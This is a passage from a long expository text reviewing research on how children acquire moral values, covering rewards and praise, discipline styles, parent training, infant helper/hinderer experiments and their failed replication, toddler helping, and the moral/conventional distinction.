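In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan combined 128 experiments on rewards and later interest, many of them with adults. People promised a tangible reward just for doing a task later chose to do it less than people who got no reward, by an average of 0.40 standard deviations. Unexpected rewards had almost no effect. Praise increased how much people chose to do the task by 0.33 standard deviations overall, but the increase for children was only about 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero.

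Judy Cameron and David Pierce had reached a much milder conclusion from about a hundred studies. In *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996), they insisted that rewards do harm only under "a highly restricted set of conditions" that are easy to avoid. Deci's group objected that Cameron and Pierce had averaged results from interesting tasks with results from dull ones. Including dull tasks hides the harm done on interesting ones, because a prize can't reduce a child's liking for a task the child never liked.

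Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, analysed dull and interesting tasks separately. They found that rewards increased later interest in dull tasks. For interesting tasks, promised prizes reduced later interest when they were only loosely tied to how well people performed. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001), in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, replied that a new analysis by Cameron's group seemed to contain the same types of errors as the earlier ones. In 2026, *The effect of choice and reward on motivation and performance* still called the effect of performance-based rewards controversial.

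Both sides find that promising people a prize merely for doing something they enjoy can reduce how much they do it later. They disagree mainly about how often adults give prizes in that way. In a synthesis of forty years of research, Christopher Cerasoli and colleagues (2014) found that intrinsic motivation predicts performance even when people also receive incentives. That finding is about how well people perform, not whether they continue once the incentives end.

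It is also unclear how far the main result applies to morality. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* (2013) notes that nearly all the experiments in the large meta-analyses used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing. A girl who likes sharing with her brother may respond to a reward as the children who liked felt-tip pens did. If she hates sharing, a sticker may get her to try it. Warneken and Tomasello allow that rewards could be useful when a child is shy or has little inclination to help.

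### Why praise differs from prizes

A child can learn something about what she has done from praise without gaining a new reason to do it. If a father says "that was kind" after his daughter shares with her brother, she can still think that she shared because he was hungry. If her father says "share and you'll get a sticker", the sticker is an obvious other explanation. Praise could presumably have the same effect if she began sharing to get it.

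Joan Grusec and Erica Redler (1980) compared two kinds of praise. Children won marbles in a game and, with some encouragement, gave a few to poor children. The experimenter told some of them that giving was a nice and helpful thing to do, and told others that they were nice and helpful people. Among eight-year-olds, both kinds of praise increased giving in the same situation, but only praise for the child's character clearly carried over to new chances to be generous, including some weeks later. Neither kind carried over among five-year-olds, while both did among ten-year-olds.

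This suggests that eight-year-olds used the remark to work out what sort of people they were, which psychologists call self-attribution. A behaviourist could reply that "helpful person" is a label that fits many situations, much as Eysenck thought the word "naughty" spread fear from one misdeed to another. But both remarks were pleasant to hear, so even on that account the difference comes from what the words meant.

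Describing a child's character has risks too. Christopher Bryan and colleagues (2014) found that children aged three to six helped more when adults talked about "being a helper" than when they talked about "helping". Emily Foster-Hanson and colleagues (2020) then had four- and five-year-olds make mistakes while trying to help, such as spilling milk. Afterwards, children who had been asked to "be helpers" were less willing to help than those who had been asked "to help". They may have taken the mistakes as evidence that they weren't helpers.

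### Explaining the harm

Martin Hoffman, an American psychologist who studied empathy, distinguished and named three kinds of discipline. If a girl snatches her brother's biscuit, her father can use his power over her by smacking her or taking away her toys (power assertion). He can turn away from her coldly (love withdrawal). Or he can point to the victim by saying, "Look, he's crying because you took his biscuit" (induction).

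Hoffman thought that induction works by showing a child how her behaviour affects someone else. When a father explains to his daughter that she has upset her brother, she feels some of her brother's distress, realises that she caused it, and feels guilty. Her father may have to be firm to get her attention, but if he frightens her too much, she will think about him and herself instead. With repetition she should remember the reason and forget who gave it, so the standard eventually seems her own.

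Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein (1967) found that 12- and 13-year-olds whose mothers used more induction generally showed more guilt and consideration for others, while power assertion went with less of both. The pattern was clearest in middle-class families. This is only a correlation, but experiments give some support to the idea that induction influences children. Leon Kuczynski (1983) asked nine- and ten-year-olds to do a dull job without being distracted by toys. After the adult left, the children kept to the job better if they had been told how disobedience would affect someone else rather than how it would affect them.

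Grazyna Kochanska, a developmental psychologist, distinguished two kinds of obedience in studies where mothers asked toddlers to tidy up toys or to leave some attractive ones alone. A child who keeps tidying with evident enthusiasm and without reminders shows what Kochanska calls committed compliance. If he stops whenever his mother stops prompting him, his compliance is only situational. Kochanska and Nazan Aksan (1995) observed 103 children aged 26 to 41 months and found that committed compliance was associated with following the mother's rules when alone, whereas situational compliance was not. Two children can therefore look equally obedient while a parent is watching but differ in how far they have accepted the rule.

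Kochanska and her colleagues later followed about a hundred children from 14 to 45 months. More fearful children showed more committed compliance when their mothers told them not to touch something, but not when told to tidy up. That fits Mowrer's account of how fear teaches restraint, and it also shows that fear does little to make a child keep working at something tedious. In other work, Kochanska found that gentle discipline predicted stronger conscience in fearful toddlers. For fearless ones, a warm and secure relationship with the mother was a better predictor.

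### Physical punishment and the direction of cause

Elizabeth Gershoff (2002) combined 88 studies of physical punishment by parents. Punishment was associated with much greater immediate compliance, by about 1.13 standard deviations, though this figure came from only five studies. It was also associated with more aggression and weaker internalisation of moral standards, each by roughly a third of a standard deviation. Gershoff and Andrew Grogan-Kaylor (2016) did a similar analysis of smacking alone, leaving out the harsher punishments that some earlier studies had included. Using data on about 161,000 children, they linked smacking to worse results on 13 of 17 outcomes and better results on none.

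Whether smacking makes children's behaviour worse is harder to establish, because badly behaved children get smacked more. Kathleen Anderson, Hugh Lytton and David Romney (1986) directly tested whether children's behaviour affects how adults treat them. They observed mothers of boys with and without serious conduct problems interacting with their own sons and with other people's. Both groups of mothers were more negative and demanding with the boys who had conduct problems. Smacking and bad behaviour could also be linked because parents pass on genes that affect both their own tempers and their children's.

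Longitudinal studies partly separate the effects of smacking from the behaviour that prompts it by comparing children who behaved equally badly to begin with. Christopher Ferguson (2013) combined such studies and found that smacking still predicted slightly more bad behaviour later. Robert Larzelere and colleagues (2010) pointed out that the same statistical methods make sending children to their rooms, and even psychotherapy, look harmful. Families use all of these more when a child's behaviour is getting worse, which a single earlier measurement can't fully capture.

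A few small randomised trials have tested smacking, because clinicians once taught parents to smack children who wouldn't stay in time-out (a few minutes on a chair away from anything interesting). In the 1980s Mark Roberts and colleagues compared this with briefly putting the child in a room behind a barrier. Both methods made defiant preschoolers more obedient, and smacking had no clear advantage. The trials measured short-term obedience, not what either method does to a child's conscience.

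### Training parents to reward and punish consistently

The best evidence that external reinforcement matters comes from programmes for families of disruptive children. Many draw on the work of Gerald Patterson, who recorded how family members reward each other at home for behaving badly. For example, a mother refuses her son a biscuit, he screams, and she gives in. The biscuit rewards his screaming, and the quiet that follows rewards her for giving in. Trainers in these programmes teach parents to praise ordinary good behaviour, ignore minor whining, give clear instructions and respond to defiance with the same mild consequence each time, such as time-out.

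These programmes work fairly well. Mairead Furlong and colleagues (2012) combined 13 trials of group training for parents of children aged three to twelve, most of them fully randomised. By the parents' own ratings, conduct problems fell by 0.53 standard deviations compared with untreated families, which would make the average treated child better behaved than about 70 per cent of untreated ones. Independent assessments also showed a fall, of 0.44, which matters because parents who have spent weeks on a course may want to see improvement. Ankie Menting and colleagues (2013) reviewed 50 studies of one widely used programme, the Incredible Years, and found smaller effects of 0.27 for disruptive behaviour and 0.23 for prosocial behaviour.

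It is less certain how much of this comes from reward itself. Jennifer Kaminski and colleagues (2008) analysed 77 evaluations and found larger effects where programmes taught time-out and consistency, encouraged warm interaction, and had parents practise with their own child. Patty Leijten and colleagues (2019) compared 156 trials and found that programmes teaching praise and natural or logical consequences did better. But programmes that teach praise may differ in other ways, and parents who learn to praise often shout less too. Experiments on single parental responses can separate these changes. Daniela Owen and colleagues (2012) reviewed such experiments and found that reprimands increased compliance fairly reliably, while the results for praise were mixed.

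The improvements usually last. Jolien van Aar and colleagues (2017) found that, on average, children's behaviour hardly changed between the end of training and follow-ups of up to three years. However, researchers in many trials offer the training to the comparison families after a few months, which ends the randomised comparison. Stephen Scott and colleagues (2014) followed up two London trials for much longer. In one, clinics had treated the children for serious problems, and those whose parents had received the training had fewer antisocial traits as adolescents. In the other, which recruited at-risk children through schools, the researchers found no lasting benefit.

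Good behaviour years after a parenting course may not mean that a child's values have changed, because the parents may still be praising the child and enforcing consequences. If they are, reinforcement theory also predicts lasting good conduct. Behaviour at school is better evidence, because teachers usually haven't attended the course and may respond quite differently. Menting and her colleagues found smaller improvements in teachers' ratings than in parents'.

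Most trials count tantrums, defiance and fights, and researchers seldom leave the child alone with something forbidden, as Kochanska did. The closest this literature comes to measuring values is a rating of callousness, based on whether a child feels guilty after misbehaving and cares how others feel. In a trial with 209 Israeli preschoolers, Lior Somech and Yoel Elizur (2012) found that both callousness and conduct problems fell. However, the ratings came from parents who had taken part in the programme. The programme also taught them to manage their own emotions and improve their relationship with the child, so the change can't be credited to praise and consequences alone.

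## What infants prefer and how toddlers help

By the time toddlers take part in experiments on praise and prizes, their families have been thanking and scolding them for months. Researchers have therefore turned to babies to find out whether children favour helpfulness before anyone teaches them to. A six-month-old can't say who behaved badly, so the researchers watch which of two characters the baby reaches for or looks at.

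### The climber on the hill

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom (2007) showed babies a short play with wooden shapes. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes it in detail. The Climber, a red circle whose plastic eyes pointed toward the top of a hill, went easily up a gentle slope to a landing. It then tried a steeper slope, got a third of the way up and slid back, and on its next attempt got two-thirds of the way. It slowed as it rose and sped up as it fell, so it seemed to be struggling. On the third attempt another shape joined in. Either the Helper came from below and bumped the Climber to the top, where the Climber bounced up and down as if pleased, or the Hinderer came from above and bumped it down, and it rolled end over end to the bottom.

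The two endings alternated until the baby's interest had dropped by about half. An experimenter then held out both shapes. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the Helper. If babies reached at random, the chance of 26 or more of the 28 choosing the Helper would be less than two in a million.

To test whether babies simply like things that go up, the researchers replaced the Climber with an eyeless red block that never moved by itself, and had one shape push it up and the other push it down. New groups of babies chose the two pushers equally often. In another version, most babies preferred the Helper to a neutral shape, and the neutral shape to the Hinderer.

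The babies had nothing to gain from either shape, and it is hard to imagine that their parents had rewarded them for preferring helpers. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom raised the possibility that the capacity to evaluate others this way is "universal and unlearned". Reaching for the Helper looks like an early form of moral approval. If shard theory is right, six months of rewards for milk, warmth and smiles must have taught nearly every baby to prefer the Helper.

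### The bouncing objection

Damian Scarf and colleagues (2012) pointed out that the Climber bounced only after the Helper's push, and that babies may like bouncing. In their own version of the play, they varied when the Climber bounced. When it bounced at the bottom of the hill, after the Hinderer had pushed it down, ten-month-olds preferred the Hinderer. When it bounced after both pushes, they showed no preference.

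Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom replied that the babies in Scarf's study may not have realised that the Climber wanted to get to the top. The Climber's pupils were loose, so gravity often made it look downhill. It also moved equally fast in both directions and kept climbing between the Helper's bumps, as if it didn't need help.

Hamlin later tested both explanations with babies aged 6 to 11 months. Twenty of the 24 who watched the original films chose the Helper, compared with 9 of the 24 who watched Scarf's. She then made new films that separated the bounce from the direction of the Climber's gaze. In these, 19 of 25 babies chose the Helper when the Climber looked uphill and never bounced, compared with 12 of 25 when it bounced but had loose eyes.

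In Hamlin's laboratory, bouncing was neither necessary nor sufficient for babies to prefer the Helper. But Hamlin also failed to reproduce Scarf's finding that babies chose the Helper after watching a Climber with loose eyes bounce at the top of the hill. Babies in her study showed no preference, even though they watched Scarf's own films. If the same films can produce a preference in New Zealand but not in Canada, something other than their content affects which character babies choose.

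### Replications in other laboratories

Hamlin and her colleagues extended the finding to other plays. In one, a puppet tries to open a box with a toy inside, and in another, it drops a ball. They also reported that eight-month-olds preferred a character who tried and failed to help over one who tried and failed to hinder, which suggests that babies consider intentions. In 2013, Hamlin reported that 179 of 215 babies (83 per cent) had chosen the helper across the hill, box and ball plays.

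Other laboratories had less success. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, repeated the box play with nine-month-olds. In the original study, 75 per cent of babies that age had chosen the helper. In the first repeat, 15 of 24 did. The researchers then asked Hamlin for advice, and on her suggestion they played soft music, let the babies get used to the stage curtain and followed her detailed script for offering the puppets. With these changes and a new team of experimenters, 12 of 24 babies chose the helper.

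Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, went further to match Hamlin's methods. They used hill animations made by Hamlin and her colleague Brandon Woo, sent Hamlin recordings of 24 pilot sessions, and began the experiment only when she agreed that their procedure was close enough. Sixteen of 32 babies chose the Helper, whereas 23 of 32 had done so in Hamlin's laboratory with the same animations.

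The results of these small experiments conflict less than they seem to. A result of 16 out of 32 is compatible with a true rate between about 32 and 68 per cent, and the gap between 16 and 23 could be due to chance. Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian (2018) combined 26 published and unpublished studies of babies and toddlers and estimated that about two in three choose the helpful character. They also warned that researchers may have left negative results unpublished, and found larger effects in studies by Hamlin and her collaborators than in those by independent laboratories. Hamlin's team may be better at settling babies and offering them puppets. Small decisions about procedure or about which babies to exclude may also have favoured the expected result. Only a much larger experiment, with the methods fixed in advance, could show how strong the preference was.

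### A thousand babies

ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same experiment together, carried out that test. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, including Hamlin, reported the results in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). They fixed the hypotheses and methods in advance. Across five continents, 37 laboratories tested 1,018 babies aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, and the analysis included 567. Among babies who watched the Climber, 49.34 per cent chose the Helper. Among those who watched the shapes push a lifeless object, 55.85 per cent chose the one that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50 per cent or from the other.

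A 95 per cent confidence interval shows which true rates fit this result. If p is the share of babies who chose the Helper and n is the number who watched the Climber, the interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a cautious n of 300, the interval runs from about 44 to 55 per cent, and with n = 380 each end moves inward by less than a percentage point. For babies of this age who watch this play and then reach, the experiment therefore rules out the original 93 per cent, the 83 per cent in Hamlin's tally and Margoni and Surian's two-thirds.

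The experiment doesn't rule out a slight preference. If one baby in ten always chose the Helper because it helped, and the rest chose at random, 55 per cent would choose the Helper overall. That would still be interesting, but very different from a capacity that nearly every six-month-old shows. The experiment also doesn't show how older babies respond, or how babies respond to other kinds of helping.

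The journal published a correction to the paper later in 2025. It does not seem to have changed the main conclusion, because some of the same researchers still described the results as failing to support the hypothesis a year later. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, add that it is hard to tell whether the results reflect the phenomenon, the method or something else, such as an unknown effect of the COVID-19 pandemic. The method may well be poor, since 44 per cent of the babies were not included in the analysis, although such losses are common in this field. Salvadori and colleagues, for example, excluded 23 of 47 babies from their first attempt. But an insensitive method alone would not explain the 2007 result of 26 out of 28.

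### What babies look at

The newest positive results come from measuring where babies look, which is easier for them than reaching. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, tested 24 babies at home over video calls. In the films, a toy bear jumped about with a ball and dropped it. One rabbit rolled the ball back to the bear, while another ran off with it. After seeing each event four times, the babies saw both rabbits on the screen for 30 seconds while a recorded voice asked "Who do you like?" Twenty-two of the 24 babies looked longer at the helpful rabbit. On average, babies spent 61 per cent of their looking time on it (confidence interval 56 to 66 per cent).

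Since this experiment used older babies, a different play and a different measure, it doesn't contradict the ManyBabies result. It is fairly strong evidence that babies of this age tell the two rabbits apart, but weaker evidence that they approve of one of them. McMillan and colleagues point out that a long look can mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that the usual tasks rarely distinguish these. Woo and colleagues planned their sample size on the assumption that babies would look at the same character they would reach for. If that is right, it is puzzling that 37 laboratories found no preference in reaching. If babies don't always reach for the character they look at, they may have found the helpful rabbit more interesting without liking it better. This experiment also had no version with lifeless objects, which would have shown whether babies prefer to look at anything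 that sends a ball back.

In their second experiment, Woo and colleagues made one of the two rabbits inconsistent. For example, it returned the ball four times and then stole it once, while the other rabbit stole it every time. The 48 babies gave 54 per cent of their looking time to the more helpful rabbit, with an interval from 49 to 60 per cent. The researchers found a preference in one planned analysis but not in another that better suited the data. The babies didn't look reliably longer when the inconsistent rabbit changed its behaviour, so they may not have noticed the change. In a third experiment, the inconsistent act came first, and the researchers found no preference. Real brothers and fathers are less consistent than these rabbits, so it is unclear how useful such a preference would be to a baby outside the laboratory.

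Alessandra Geraci and colleagues (2025), again including Hamlin, tested newborns about five days old. The babies saw two animations side by side, such as one shape helping another up a hill and one shape pushing another down. They looked longer at the helping, but showed no such preference when the animations kept similar movements without the social meaning. No parent can have taught a five-day-old to value helping, so this is potentially much stronger evidence for an innate contribution than anything from six-month-olds. But the experiment measured where babies looked during the events, not whether they later favoured the shape that had helped, and independent laboratories need to repeat it before researchers can put much confidence in the result.

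Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) note in *Moral Development* that within hours of birth, babies cry more when they hear another newborn cry. Grace Martin and Russell Clark found in 1982 that newborns cried much less at recordings of their own crying, so the reaction isn't just a dislike of noise. But a baby who cries along may not be concerned about the other baby, or even know that there is one. Dahl and Srinivasan call the reaction a precursor to morality, and add that by age two, most children sometimes try to comfort people in distress.

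### Toddlers who help strangers

Toddlers can show through their actions what they want to happen, so the evidence is easier to interpret. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2006) tested 24 toddlers aged 18 months in ten situations where an adult they hardly knew had a problem. In one, the adult was hanging up clothes, dropped a peg and couldn't reach it. In another, he walked into a cabinet's closed doors with his arms full of magazines. He didn't ask for help, and he didn't thank or reward the children who gave it.

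Twenty-two of the 24 toddlers helped at least once, usually within seconds and before the adult had looked at them or mentioned the problem. Each situation also had a control version in which the adult didn't need help. For example, toddlers were less likely to pick up the peg when the adult had thrown it down on purpose, so they weren't fetching things just because they liked fetching. In six of the ten situations, they helped significantly more when the adult had a problem. The problems in the other four may have been too hard for them to understand.

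Three young chimpanzees also handed their human caretaker objects that she couldn't reach, though they didn't help reliably with the other kinds of problem. Warneken and Tomasello took this as a sign that helping has roots in the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. But people had raised these chimpanzees, so they too had a history of rewards from humans.

Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello (2012) tested whether toddlers help in order to get attention or credit. They measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen when a person is tense or alert, as the children watched an adult who needed an object he couldn't reach. Some of the children could help him. A parent gently held the others back, and then either another adult helped or nobody did. The children's pupils stayed wider when nobody helped. When another adult helped, their pupils were about as small as when the children had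 helped. If they had wanted credit, they should have been disappointed to see someone else help, and their pupils should have stayed wider.

Children might also just dislike seeing a task left unfinished. In a later experiment, Hepach and colleagues found that young children's pupils were smaller when an adult received the object he needed than when he received one that was no use to him. This suggests that the children were following what the adult needed, not only whether somebody had picked something up.

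These results are hard to explain by a wish for praise, but they fit internal reward quite well. If seeing an unmet need makes a child tense, her relief when someone meets it could reinforce whatever she did to help. Mowrer gave relief the same role in his account of how fear teaches restraint. This could explain how a child learns to help without praise, but not why the unmet need makes her tense.

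Early helping also has limits. Margarita Svetlova, Sara Nichols and Celia Brownell (2010) compared three kinds of helping in children aged 18 and 30 months. The younger children readily handed over objects that an adult needed for a task, which didn't require giving up anything they wanted. They needed many more hints to help an adult who was cold or sad, and were especially reluctant to give up something of their own.

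### What families do before the experiment

Families usually react when a toddler helps, though adults in the laboratory can avoid doing so. Audun Dahl (2015) studied helping in American homes through parents' reports and recordings of daily life. Babies began to take part in chores around their first birthday, for example by putting things away, and their relatives commonly prompted, encouraged and thanked them. Dahl and Srinivasan add that babies increasingly help and hit other people during this period, and that their families respond with strong signals of encouragement and disapproval. A child thanked for helping five times a day from her first birthday would have been thanked about 900 times by the age of 18 months. Warneken and Tomasello's toddlers may have helped without a reward because they had already learned at home that helping pleases people.

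Observation can't show whether the thanks made a difference, since parents also cheer a baby's first steps, and babies would learn to walk without the cheering. Dahl and colleagues (2017) therefore ran an experiment with 69 babies aged 13 to 18 months. An adult encouraged and praised half of them during a series of simple helping tasks and gave the others neither. Among babies under 15 months, those who were encouraged and praised helped about twice as often, and they also helped more in several later trials after the adult had stopped. Encouragement and praise made no difference among the older babies.

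This is the best evidence that social reward contributes to early helping. It also fits the finding that praise did not noticeably change how often 20-month-olds went on to help, since children may have little left to learn about simple helping by that age. In another experiment, Warneken and Tomasello (2013) found that two-year-olds helped about equally often whether their parent was out of the room, sat by silently, encouraged them to help, or ordered them to.

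But encouragement and praise came together, so the younger babies may have learned from the encouragement what the adult wanted. A 13-month-old who sees a peg on the floor may not realise that she can join in. If an adult says "Can you get it for me?", she learns that she can, and praise afterwards may add little. An experiment that gave some babies only encouragement and others only praise could separate their effects.

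### Early is not the same as innate

Warneken and Tomasello's case for an evolved disposition to help relies partly on how young the children are. But a baby who is awake for ten hours a day has had about 1,800 waking hours by the age of six months, and people have spent many of them bringing her things she wanted. She might come to like seeing someone help because it resembles times when she got what she wanted.

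Even newborns have some experience. Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer (1980) found that babies less than three days old would change how they sucked on a dummy to hear their mother's voice instead of another woman's. They had probably learned to recognise it in the womb. Experience in the womb matters less for explaining why newborns looked longer at helping than for explaining preferences about voices, because a fetus can't watch anyone climb a hill.

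Equally, a trait that appears late may owe little to learning. Boys grow beards only in their teens, for example, without being taught to. A better test of innateness is whether a trait develops in much the same way when the relevant experience differs. To test helping, researchers could follow babies in families that encourage it a lot and in families that hardly do. If both groups began to help at the same age and in the same ways, encouragement could at most speed things up. Dahl's experiment shows that encouragement can increase helping over a short session, but practice can also help a baby walk sooner. Children could be disposed to notice what others are trying to do and enjoy joining in, and still learn from their families when to do it.

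### Do babies have values?

Under Pope and Turner's broad definition, a baby who reliably reaches for helpers or turns towards milk has a value. The claim that babies start without values is therefore informative only if "values" is used in the narrower sense, which requires a lasting influence on choice or approval.

For several years, the hill experiment was the best-known evidence against that claim. It no longer is, because the largest test found no preference at the ages where the original had found a nearly universal one. This doesn't prove that babies have no values, because a single reach in an unfamiliar room is a poor measure of lasting preference. McMillan and colleagues warn that a task can reveal a preference in a group while giving little evidence of whether the same baby would respond the same way next time. For the same reason, we can't conclude that the 22 babies who looked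 longer at the helpful rabbit hold a value.

The newborn result is a more direct challenge, if it holds up. Pope already allows that infants probably have a built-in tendency to look at faces. He could reasonably reply that they also have one to look at one character helping another, and that it steers what babies learn about without being a value itself. But the genome would then have to build a response to a relation between two characters and a goal, which is far more abstract than a response to sugar on the tongue. This would weaken Pope and Turner's argument that genes can't easily specify such things, which was the reason for expecting babies to start without values.

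By 18 months, many toddlers help strangers with various problems when nobody rewards them, and by the age of two they seem to care whether a person gets help even if someone else provides it. That comes close to valuing other people's success, at least when the child gives up nothing. These findings are compatible with shard theory, since toddlers have had more than a year of internal reward by then. They are also compatible with nativism, because neither view specifies how much a child should have learned by that age.

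## How children tell moral rules from conventions

Children aged three or four can answer questions about right and wrong, so researchers needn't infer what they approve of from what they look at or reach for. In the 1970s Elliot Turiel, a former student of Kohlberg, began asking young children about different kinds of rules. Piaget and Kohlberg had both thought that small children see all rules as things that adults impose. Kohlberg believed that until about the age of six, children call an act wrong because they know people get punished for it. If that were true, behaviourists could explain young children's judgements quite easily.

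### Hitting and pyjamas

In Turiel's moral/conventional task, an interviewer asks a child the same questions about two acts, such as hitting a classmate and wearing pyjamas to school. Most children say that both are wrong. The interviewer then asks whether each act would be all right if the teacher allowed it, or at another school or in another country. The interviewer also asks how bad each act is, and why.

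Children typically say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, and at other schools too, because it hurts. They say that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it, and that other schools may have different rules. In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Sackris recounts Turiel's interview with a five-year-old boy who thought hitting would be wrong even at a school that permitted it. When the interviewer asked whether a child could go naked on warm days if the school had no rule against it, the boy said yes, "because it is the rule".

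According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, social domain theorists classify a child's answer as moral if the child thinks the act would be wrong anywhere, even if it were permitted. Seriousness alone would be a poor test, because a child may think that coming to school naked is much worse than giving someone a small shove, but that only the wrongness of coming naked depends on a rule.

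By age four, most children in these studies distinguished moral from conventional breaches. Yoo and Smetana (2022), in *Distinctions between moral and conventional judgments from early to middle childhood*, combined 95 effects from 18 studies of 2,707 children, whose average age was just over seven. They found a moderate difference overall between children's judgements of the two kinds of breach. The difference was larger when researchers asked whether permission, rules or location affected whether an act was wrong than when they asked how unacceptable it was or how much punishment it deserved. This fits poorly with the idea that children work out what is wrong from what gets punished, because one would then expect their judgements about punishment to differ especially clearly between the two. The size of the difference also depended on which rules the researchers chose.

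*The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances* reports how 93 children's judgements changed between the ages of two and a half and three and a half. The children watched puppets commit moral breaches, by hurting someone or destroying property, and conventional ones, by sorting things incorrectly. The correlation between children's judgements of the two kinds fell from 0.78 at two and a half to 0.30 a year later.

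The younger children may have seen a difference despite the high early correlation. If every child thought hurting was worse than sorting incorrectly, but strict children were strict about both, the correlation would still be high. Some two-year-olds may also have objected to everything. But the fall in the correlation gives some support to Kohlberg's idea that children begin with a general sense of rules and later divide it, although he expected the division to happen years later. Children's early judgements of conventional breaches also predicted their later judgements of moral ones, so learning about rules in general may contribute to moral judgement.

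### Do adults respond to both in the same way?

Adults scold children for hitting and also for breaking conventions. Suppose a girl has learned that she gets a scolding worth −1 for hitting and for wearing pyjamas to school. The simple update rule moves V towards −1 for both acts. If the teacher now permits both, the girl should no longer expect a scolding for either, so she should say that both are all right. Children don't say this, so they must have learned something besides which acts adults punish.

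This argument assumes that hitting and wearing pyjamas have the same consequences apart from the rule. In *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*, Nucci and Turiel (1976) reported 98 breaches they had observed at four Californian preschools. Adults responded with almost equal intensity to moral breaches (1.42 on average) and conventional ones (1.45). But other children, almost always the victims, responded to 82.5 per cent of the moral breaches and only 4 of the 50 conventional ones. Two-thirds of their responses were emotional, such as crying or angry commands, and a third were physical, such as hitting back.

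The teachers also gave different explanations. After a moral breach, they usually talked about the victim's injury or loss, or encouraged the victim to say how he felt. After a conventional one, they mostly told the child what to do, and sometimes stated the rule. In the full results, published in 1978, adults and children responded to moral breaches about equally often, but still almost only adults responded to conventional ones. Judith Smetana found a similar pattern among toddlers in day care in 1984. Adults may not respond to both kinds of breach with equal intensity at home, where Audun Dahl found that mothers insisted more firmly when infants hurt someone than when they made a mess.

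A defender of reinforcement can use these findings. If a girl hits her brother, he screams and may hit her back, whatever their teacher thinks. Suppose his reaction has a value of −1 for her, and the teacher's scolding another −1. The learned value V then approaches −2 for hitting and −1 for wearing pyjamas. If the teacher permits both, only hitting still has an unpleasant result for her. Even a child who cared only about her own comfort might therefore say that hitting is wrong when the teacher permits it, and also at other schools, where children presumably scream too.

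So the usual argument doesn't rule out reinforcement. But children explain their answers by citing the victim's pain rather than the danger of being hit back. They can also judge acts with unfamiliar consequences. Philip Zelazo, Charles Helwig and Anna Lau (1996) told children aged three to five about a strange animal that felt pain when stroked and pleasure when hit. Most of the children judged actions toward the animal by whether they caused pain, even though being scolded for hitting would have taught them that hitting is wrong.

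Maltreated children provide another test of whether parental discipline teaches the distinction, because their parents' discipline has often been unusually harsh or largely absent. In 1984 Smetana and two colleagues compared 12 abused preschoolers, 16 neglected ones and 16 who had not been maltreated. All three groups distinguished moral breaches from conventional ones, though with so few children, the researchers could have missed a fairly large difference between the groups. The result is evidence that the distinction does not come from ordinary parental discipline, but the maltreated children may have learned it by seeing classmates cry when someone hit them.

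What adults say may also matter. In *Caregivers' Moral Reasoning Predicts Young Children's Aggressive, Prosocial, and Moral Development*, Essler and Paulus recorded how caregivers responded to moral breaches in daily life. Besides the link stated in the title, they found that responses such as reprimands and physical interventions predicted distress and anger in the children. These are only correlations, and parents may reason more with children who are already easier to reason with.

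### Chicken after a funeral

Turiel thinks that moral rules concern harm, justice and rights. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and two colleagues (1987) disputed this after interviewing orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar and residents of a middle-class neighbourhood in Chicago. Both groups condemned a man who kicked a sleeping dog. The Indians also thought it immoral for a son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father died, and for a widow to eat fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either. Perhaps, then, the children in Turiel's studies had simply learned which rules Americans consider moral.

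Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied in 1987 that the two groups disagreed about the facts. The Indians believed that if the son ate chicken, his father's soul would not receive salvation. They also believed that fish would stimulate the widow's sexual appetite and might lead her to offend her husband's spirit. So the Indians may have been condemning harm, as the Americans were when they condemned kicking the dog.

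This is a good reply, but it gives a large role to learning from other people. A child in Bhubaneswar can see that a kicked dog is in pain, but she has to be told what happens to a dead man's soul, or infer it from how people talk and behave.

Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues (1993) tried to rule out hidden harm by writing stories in which offensive acts seemed to hurt nobody. In one, a car kills a family's dog and the family cooks and eats it. The researchers also asked participants whether anybody had been hurt. People in Recife, a poorer Brazilian city, were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral breaches. But social class made a much larger difference than city, and poorer people were more likely to treat the acts as moral breaches in all three cities studied.

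Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Shweder and Haidt both asked whether someone should stop or punish the person who did the act, but domain theorists don't use punishment to decide whether a judgement is moral. People may also privately doubt that an act is harmless, even when the story describes it as harmless. Haidt later helped develop moral foundations theory, which includes purity among several innate moral concerns.

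In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) cite a study in which children in traditional Arab villages in Israel mostly treated mixed-sex bathing and calling a teacher by his first name as moral matters. They also cite Shaun Nichols, who found that American children thought disgusting table manners were serious and wrong, even if they were permitted, and wherever they happened. Beliefs about harm can't easily explain all of these findings, unless "harm" includes anything that people find upsetting.

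### Harm with permission

Kelly and colleagues also doubted that people always give moral answers about harm. Earlier researchers had asked about schoolyard offences such as hair-pulling, even when the participants were psychopathic murderers in prison. Kelly's group asked 1,635 adults online about a wider range of acts. Each person read two versions of one story, and for six of the stories the versions differed in whether an authority had forbidden the act. These were the percentages who said it was OK:

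| Act | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
|---|---:|---:|
| A teacher spanks a disruptive pupil | 5 | 44 |
| A sergeant abuses trainees in a mock interrogation | 9 | 58 |
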